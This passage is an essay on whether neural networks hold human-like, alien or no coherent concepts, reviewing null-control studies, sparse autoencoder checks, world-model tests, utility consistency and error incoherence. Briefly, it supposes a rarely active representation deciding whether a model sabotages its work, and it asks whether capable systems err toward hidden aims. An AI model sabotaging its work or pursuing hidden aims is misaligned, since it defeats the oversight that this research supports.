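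Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Two species of bee may both see ultraviolet markings on a flower, but we still can't see them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that networks could likewise converge on a distinction that people can't describe.

Convergence could even move networks away from human concepts as they improve, if the best way to describe the world is very unlike ours. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts this for theoretical concepts, since physicists have replaced most of the ones the ancient Greeks used, but not for "dog", because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. That division seems sensible. It also suggests that we should expect networks to agree with people on the photographs and captions in these studies anyway.

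Huh and colleagues found that the way colours occur together in photographs, or colour words in text, gives roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from the Platonic hypothesis: if brains share the representation that networks are approaching, then larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle both pictures and text should match brain recordings better. These comparisons with people are good tests of whether networks have human concepts, but a network could match every human concept and still use others.

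### Models that learned from people

Language models have a more direct reason to share our concepts, since they learn mostly from text people wrote. Tracking the distinctions the writer was making helps a model predict the next word of a recipe or a court judgment.

This applies even to concepts that no one has to form in order to make sense of the world. In the discussion of Wentworth's project, one commenter thinks "justice" is less likely than "tree" to be a natural abstraction, because it depends on human instincts and history. But the commenter and Wentworth agree that a concept becomes useful for prediction if enough influential people use it. Learning "justice" should therefore help a model that processes millions of arguments about fairness, wherever the concept came from.

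The same fact makes agreement between language models weaker evidence about the world. Two students who give the same answer may have used the same textbook. Training on human text also doesn't guarantee that a model has only human concepts, because text contains regularities that its writers never noticed. There is less reason to expect human concepts if developers train a model further by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, however it reaches them. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it learned without human games.

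### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the hope that networks are understandable into an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, and in its weak version, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit both versions to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", but they leave that notion for others to define and offer no arguments for either version.

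They do suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people could similarly understand whatever another intelligence understands, given enough time, good explanations and tools to make up for their limited memory. But running a program isn't the same as understanding it. A patient person could work through all of a network's multiplications with a pencil and learn no more than the engineer who found 0.42 at neuron 456, so the analogy helps only if it is combined with an account of understanding that requires more than carrying out the computation.

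Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the conjecture a precondition for mechanistic interpretability. Even if they're right, that isn't evidence that the conjecture is true, just as an interpreter's need for charity doesn't guarantee that a charitable interpretation exists. They may also overstate how much interpretability depends on the conjecture, since researchers who understand only a minority of a model's representations can still find some faults, such as the badly translated training data that made a version of Claude answer in Russian.

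The strong version is false if people could never understand even one important representation. Failed attempts to understand one don't show that it's impossible, since researchers eventually explained even the networks that multiply modulo a prime. It would be more convincing to prove, for example, that some useful computation has no explanation that a person could learn and use to predict its results. But until somebody defines the complexity class, a defender of the strong version can always say that the counterexample lies outside it.

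The weak version is easier to test. Researchers could teach people about the representations that affect a network's behaviour most, then measure how much of its behaviour they can predict on new inputs. If the proportion stayed low despite better teaching, and fell as networks became more capable, the conjecture would become hard to believe. A high proportion would be less conclusive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by variance explained, but a representation that is active on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the variance, even if it determines whether the model sabotages its work.

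## What would show that nothing coherent is there

Anyone who hopes that people can understand whatever matters in a network is assuming that there is something in it to understand. Some of a network's directions, or some of its apparent beliefs and aims, may be as meaningless as the letters a cat types when it walks across a keyboard. A researcher's failure to make sense of them is not enough to show this.

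### Three hypotheses about one direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model that is strongly active on about one passage in fifty, and she can't work out what those passages have in common. The direction may represent something people have a concept for but that she hasn't thought of yet (familiar structure), it may represent something people have no concept for (unfamiliar structure), or it may have no structure.

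A network is a fixed calculation, so even a random direction has a definite level of activity on every passage, which anyone with the weights can compute. "No structure" therefore has to mean no more structure than a random direction has, which at least gives a researcher a baseline.

| Test | Familiar structure | Unfamiliar structure | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: does a short description replace the list of passages? | Yes, a phrase in ordinary language | Yes, perhaps a small program, but no phrase that helps a person | No more than for an arbitrary direction |
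| Intervention: what happens when she strengthens it? | The output changes as the concept predicts | The output changes in a regular way that nobody can describe well | Much the same as pushing an arbitrary direction equally hard |
| New inputs: does anything predict its activity? | A person who knows the label does | A program trained on its past activity does, but people don't | Neither does better than for an arbitrary direction |
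| Repetition: does it come back when she retrains the network? | Usually | Often | Only by chance |

Familiar and unfamiliar structure differ only in what people can do with the direction. People will fail to label a direction whether its structure is unfamiliar or absent, so failed labels alone can't distinguish these two cases, as with the clicks under the ice. But researchers can run the tests in the table, and the two cases differ on every one.

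Those tests can also miss real structure. Networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same circuit, so a real mechanism may not reappear after retraining. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with dictionary entries, the effects were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the steering and the surrounding text. A single intervention with no recognisable effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents nothing.

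Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a search can miss most of the features that are present. Failing to find features therefore doesn't show that they are absent. They chose 3,200 directions as features and made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 features at a time. Then they trained four standard designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the right number of dictionary entries and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real networks, every design explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, that design found 99.9% of them and another found three out of 3,200.

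### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for their number, so some regions passed by chance.

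*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) borrows the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The salmon is a null control, and the obvious equivalent for a trained network is a network of the same design with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

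- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with new random weights, matched to the trained ones in average and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained lists of numbers that stand for words at the input and output
- the trained model, fed fresh random noise in place of every word

They trained autoencoders on each version and drew 100 entries at random from each autoencoder. To score each entry's automatic label, they asked a language model to use the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage really activated the entry. They expected scores no better than chance on the noise version. The random networks' scores were much closer to the trained network's than to the noise version's, across model sizes and layers.

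The random networks did well because a given word always enters as the same list of numbers. Random layers scramble that list in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can still pick it out. In one random version of the largest model, an entry responded to the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives of size. The label was roughly right about the text, but it revealed nothing about what the network had learned, because the network had learned nothing beyond the lists of numbers for its words.

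Such an entry correlates with the word, which is enough for it to represent smallness on a theory based only on information. If the theory also requires use, the entry represents nothing, because a random network does nothing sensible with it. The control is therefore a problem mainly for researchers who treat a good label as evidence of a mechanism.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some entries that responded to many different words still had accurate labels. In the random networks, entries mostly kept responding to only one word or a few. The autoencoders were picking up something that training had added, but the average labelling score didn't reflect it.

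### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite control, keeping the language model trained and making the autoencoder partly random. In one version they fixed the directions of all the dictionary entries at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, which decides when each entry is active. In a third they let the directions move during training, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the headline comparisons:

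| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure is the most surprising. A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French, and one would expect such an edit to require entries that correspond to something in the model.

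However, the version with limited movement, which produced that editing score, is less random than it sounds. Its directions could move up to about 37° from where they started. That is far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with whatever direction training favours, which leaves plenty of room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62 and the variance explained was 0.58. With a fixed encoder, about 30% of the entries got labels with an accuracy above 0.7. So the usual scores are poor at detecting that a dictionary's training was restricted, but a truly random dictionary still does noticeably worse on most of them.

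The exception is concept detection, where completely fixed random directions did as well as trained ones in at least one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries will contain a few that match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

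### Three points above a random network

In an invented example of a null control, a researcher trains a probe to tell from a network's activations whether a customer's message is a complaint. Half the messages are complaints, so guessing would score 0.50, and the probe scores 0.75. She then trains the same probe on a network with random weights, and it scores 0.72, so the 0.75 is little evidence that the first network learned to represent complaints.

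The trained network beats guessing by 25 points, but the random network beats it by 22. Words like "refund" are common in complaints, and they affect the activations even in an untrained network. Training added about three points, roughly a tenth of the gap between the random network's 0.72 and a perfect score.

Even those three points might be luck, since one random network may differ from the next. *The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating the analysis on $B$ random networks and calculating

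$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

If she uses 99 random networks and 12 of them reach 0.75, $\hat{p}$ = 13/100 = 0.13, and she has no good evidence that training added anything. If none reaches 0.75, $\hat{p}$ = 0.01, and she can be fairly confident that training made a difference, but the difference is still about three points.

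The real results in *The Dead Salmons* are similar. In BERT, an early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of the model in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did better. In a small Pythia model, the word lists alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the gap between trained and random was far too large to be chance.

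On this evidence, the researcher in the invented example should give up her claim that the network has learned to recognise complaints. But she shouldn't conclude that the network contains nothing relevant. It may use the trace of "refund" to choose an apologetic reply, which a random network can't do, and she would have to intervene to find out. Even a much larger gap wouldn't prove that "complaint" was the right label, because other explanations could pass the same test.

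### A map with impossible streets

A network can pass this kind of control easily and still lack the structure researchers expected. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example named a starting point and a destination and listed the turns between them. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from slightly altered ones and some from random walks.

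Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore added two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, it should recognise continuations that are possible after one but not the other. A perfect score on every test is 1.

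| Training | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Their method added a false street only when real streets could not account for the directions. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

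A network with the right map might still make occasional mistakes, and these could add false streets to a map drawn from its directions. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took directions from the true map and introduced errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one than the network's was. The control is well chosen because it tests the most charitable explanation of the network's errors.

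The network may still contain information about Manhattan. A probe could nearly always identify the current location on a route, and the random-walk network distinguished different places perfectly. But it often failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent. Similarly, some commuters can get from home to work and from home to the dentist without realising that the two routes cross.

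The difference appeared when Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 66% of the time, down from 99%. With 10% replaced, the rate fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid directions about half the time with 75% of its turns replaced.

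The scores depend partly on a threshold, since the researchers counted the network as allowing any turn to which it gave a probability above 1%. The detours and the impossible streets are harder to attribute to that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't need one.

### A different law for every galaxy

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Then they trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs.

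Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tried five samples of simulated galaxies and got a different formula for each. For one sample, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

A search for formulas always returns a formula, just as the analysis of the salmon returned a brain region. Five unrelated answers therefore suggest that there was no law to find, and it would be a mistake to attribute belief in five strange laws to the network. The search could have found a law if there had been one. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, speeds and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law from that model's answers every time.

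In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. After training, the best direction for reading a bin's position explained about 86% of the variance. The network therefore had a spatial map, but it was too rough to calculate distances from, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

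Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up. The transformer then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path so far, as Johannes Kepler did. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. The earlier result therefore applies to one way of training a transformer, not to transformers in general. Searching a network for one particular theory can also mislead, because someone who looked for Newton's forces in the network that fits ellipses would find none, even though that network models the orbits coherently.

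Similar caution applies to Othello. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predict Othello moves and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. A network that only has to predict legal moves gains little by distinguishing two boards that allow the same ones. Its picture of the board is coarser than the researchers expected, but people can easily describe it.

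### Many small rules

Some mechanisms make sense in pieces but not as a whole. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined, neuron by neuron, how several language models do short sums. They found many neurons that each followed a simple rule, such as being active when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, and that each made certain answers more likely. Together, these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found neither a general method nor a memorised table. Vafa and colleagues cite this result, and a similar one for an Othello network, to support their own.

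Given 47 + 85, for example, one rule might favour answers between 120 and 140, another answers that end in 2, and a third multiples of 3. Together, the first two leave 122 and 132, and the third rules out 122. The model would reach 132 without any rule that adds the numbers and without carrying a one.

The model may not use an algorithm for addition, but what a particular neuron contributes can be explained clearly in terms a child would understand. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide up a network, because mechanisms exist at several levels and different levels suit different purposes. That seems right here. The collection of rules has plenty of structure, and it looks incoherent only to someone who expected long addition. The finding comes from 2024 models doing short sums without writing anything down, so it may not describe how later models solve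 long problems.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the parts of a network make less sense. It compares small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The others learned to draw the same pictures by ordinary training. The two kinds of network produced essentially identical pictures but were organised differently inside. Changing one weight in an evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in an ordinarily trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the ordinarily trained networks fractured, because they handle one thing in several unconnected places, and entangled,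 because they mix unrelated things together.

These networks are tiny and each draws a single picture, so they are weak evidence about language models, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to language models as a hypothesis. The comparison also favours the evolved networks, because people chose their ancestors over many generations, perhaps partly because small changes to them produced recognisable variations. Still, it shows that a flawless output doesn't guarantee interpretable parts. If changing single weights produced only distortions, a researcher would be right to suspect that those weights had no separate meaning, although some combination of them might.

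### Whether models have consistent preferences

The dispute about aims concerns whole systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made language models choose which of two outcomes they preferred. They then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a score, and checked how well it accounted for the choices. Larger models were more consistent and, in particular, seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

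That isn't luck, because a model that chose at random between each pair and stuck to the result would produce such loops in a quarter of all trios (two of the eight possible patterns are loops). But doing better than chance doesn't show that a model has preferences about the outcomes. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would have no such preferences, yet it would never produce a loop. Consistency is good evidence of an aim only if it persists when the length, order and wording of the descriptions change.

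*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this kind of stability for cultural values, such as how much weight a model gives to the individual versus the group. It found that changes in presentation that should not matter shifted the answers considerably. A model's apparent agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and models responded erratically when told to adopt a culture's point of view.

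The two sets of results are compatible. A model may rank outcomes consistently while the format stays the same and rank them differently when the format changes. The ranking would then depend on the format as well as the model, and the fitted scores would be a weaker guide to the model's behavior in new situations than they suggest. If different wordings call up different characters, each character might still be consistent. To test whether a ranking holds across wordings, a researcher could fit the scores with one set of wordings and use them to predict choices with another.

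### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study incoherence through mistakes. They ask whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. Their method is to run a model many times on the same task and split its error into a part that is the same every time, called bias, and a part that varies from run to run, called variance:

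$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

In a simplified version, a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its average squared error is $1-p$, which is the sum of a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Two models might each get half of ten questions right on average. If one always fails the same five, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If the other has an even chance on every question, its error of 0.5 is half bias and half variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

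Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error was random. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models failed more incoherently than smaller ones. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their consistent errors shrank faster than their random ones, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

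This is some evidence against the idea that a capable system always errs in the direction of a hidden aim. But the measure describes only a model's errors. In the simplified version, a model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance. It is 90% incoherent by this measure, yet far more reliable than either of the other two. So a rising share of random error may partly mean that the model has stopped making the same mistakes every time.

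Neither consistent errors nor high variance shows whether a system has an aim. A clock that is always ten minutes slow makes consistent errors but has no aim. A model that adopts one of two characters at random on each run would have high variance even if each character had a clear aim.

### The reply from charity

A follower of Davidson can accept all these results and still deny that they show a system with nothing to interpret. Vafa and colleagues could call the network's map impossible only because they read its "East" as east, which they could do only because nearly all its turns were legal. Likewise, two answers can contradict each other only if both mean something. The sounds of cracking ice can't contradict each other, because they mean nothing. On this view, we can find local incoherence only in a system that is mostly coherent, so each discovery of it is also evidence that interpretation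 has mostly worked.

The defender can add that human thinking is no more orderly, yet nobody concludes that people have no beliefs or desires. Patients think better of an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. Plenty of adults add with a mixture of memorised sums, rounding and guesswork, and find their way around a city they couldn't draw a map of.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few contradictions that a model has no beliefs. But the background of correct output doesn't always come from the system. The researchers gave the tokens their meanings when they built the training data, and a network can produce legal moves without representing what those moves are about. The program that drops discs at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without representing the board. Correct output therefore supports the reply only if producing it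 requires representing the subject matter.

The comparison with people also omits how they respond to their own contradictions. A patient who notices that she has given conflicting answers about the same operation usually feels she has to change one, and her later answers reflect the change. The contradiction is a lapse from a standard of consistency that she otherwise tries to meet. A model may do the same, and researchers can check by pointing out the contradiction and then asking again in different words, so that the model can't copy wording from the earlier conversation.

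### What would defeat the reply

The evidence needed depends on which part of a system the claim is about. Charity is a principle about interpreting speakers, so it gives no reason to assume that a single direction in a network is meaningful. A researcher has good reason to stop looking for a direction's meaning if strengthening it has no more effect than strengthening arbitrary directions, if programs predict its activity no better than they predict theirs, and if nothing similar appears in retrained networks. She should first try several layers and strengths, and more than one dictionary, because the direction might be part of a larger structure that makes sense only as a whole. A negative result would not show that the rest of the network is incoherent.

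For a subject such as geography or gravity, the reply fails if the system's answers don't fit together and no simpler account of the subject makes them fit. The orbit network comes close to failing this test on forces, where it has five unrelated formulas, but not on positions. The Othello networks don't fail it, because a coarser picture of the board accounts for many of their errors. In the Manhattan case, the control with random errors rules out a correct map with random mistakes added, but a set of half-connected routes might still explain most of what the network does.

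The reply is hardest to defeat for a whole system, because an interpreter can nearly always blame a contradiction on a misunderstanding. Dennett's test of prediction could show that her interpretation is wrong. She would attribute beliefs and aims to the model from some of its answers and choices, then predict what it does in new situations and under new wordings. A rival would predict the same behaviour from superficial features such as the order of the options, the length of the descriptions and the phrasing of the request. Suppose the rival did at least as well on subject after subject, the model's contradictions came and went with the wording, and pointing them out changed at most its next answer. Then she should conclude that the model has no beliefs or aims of its own, even if every sentence it writes is good English.
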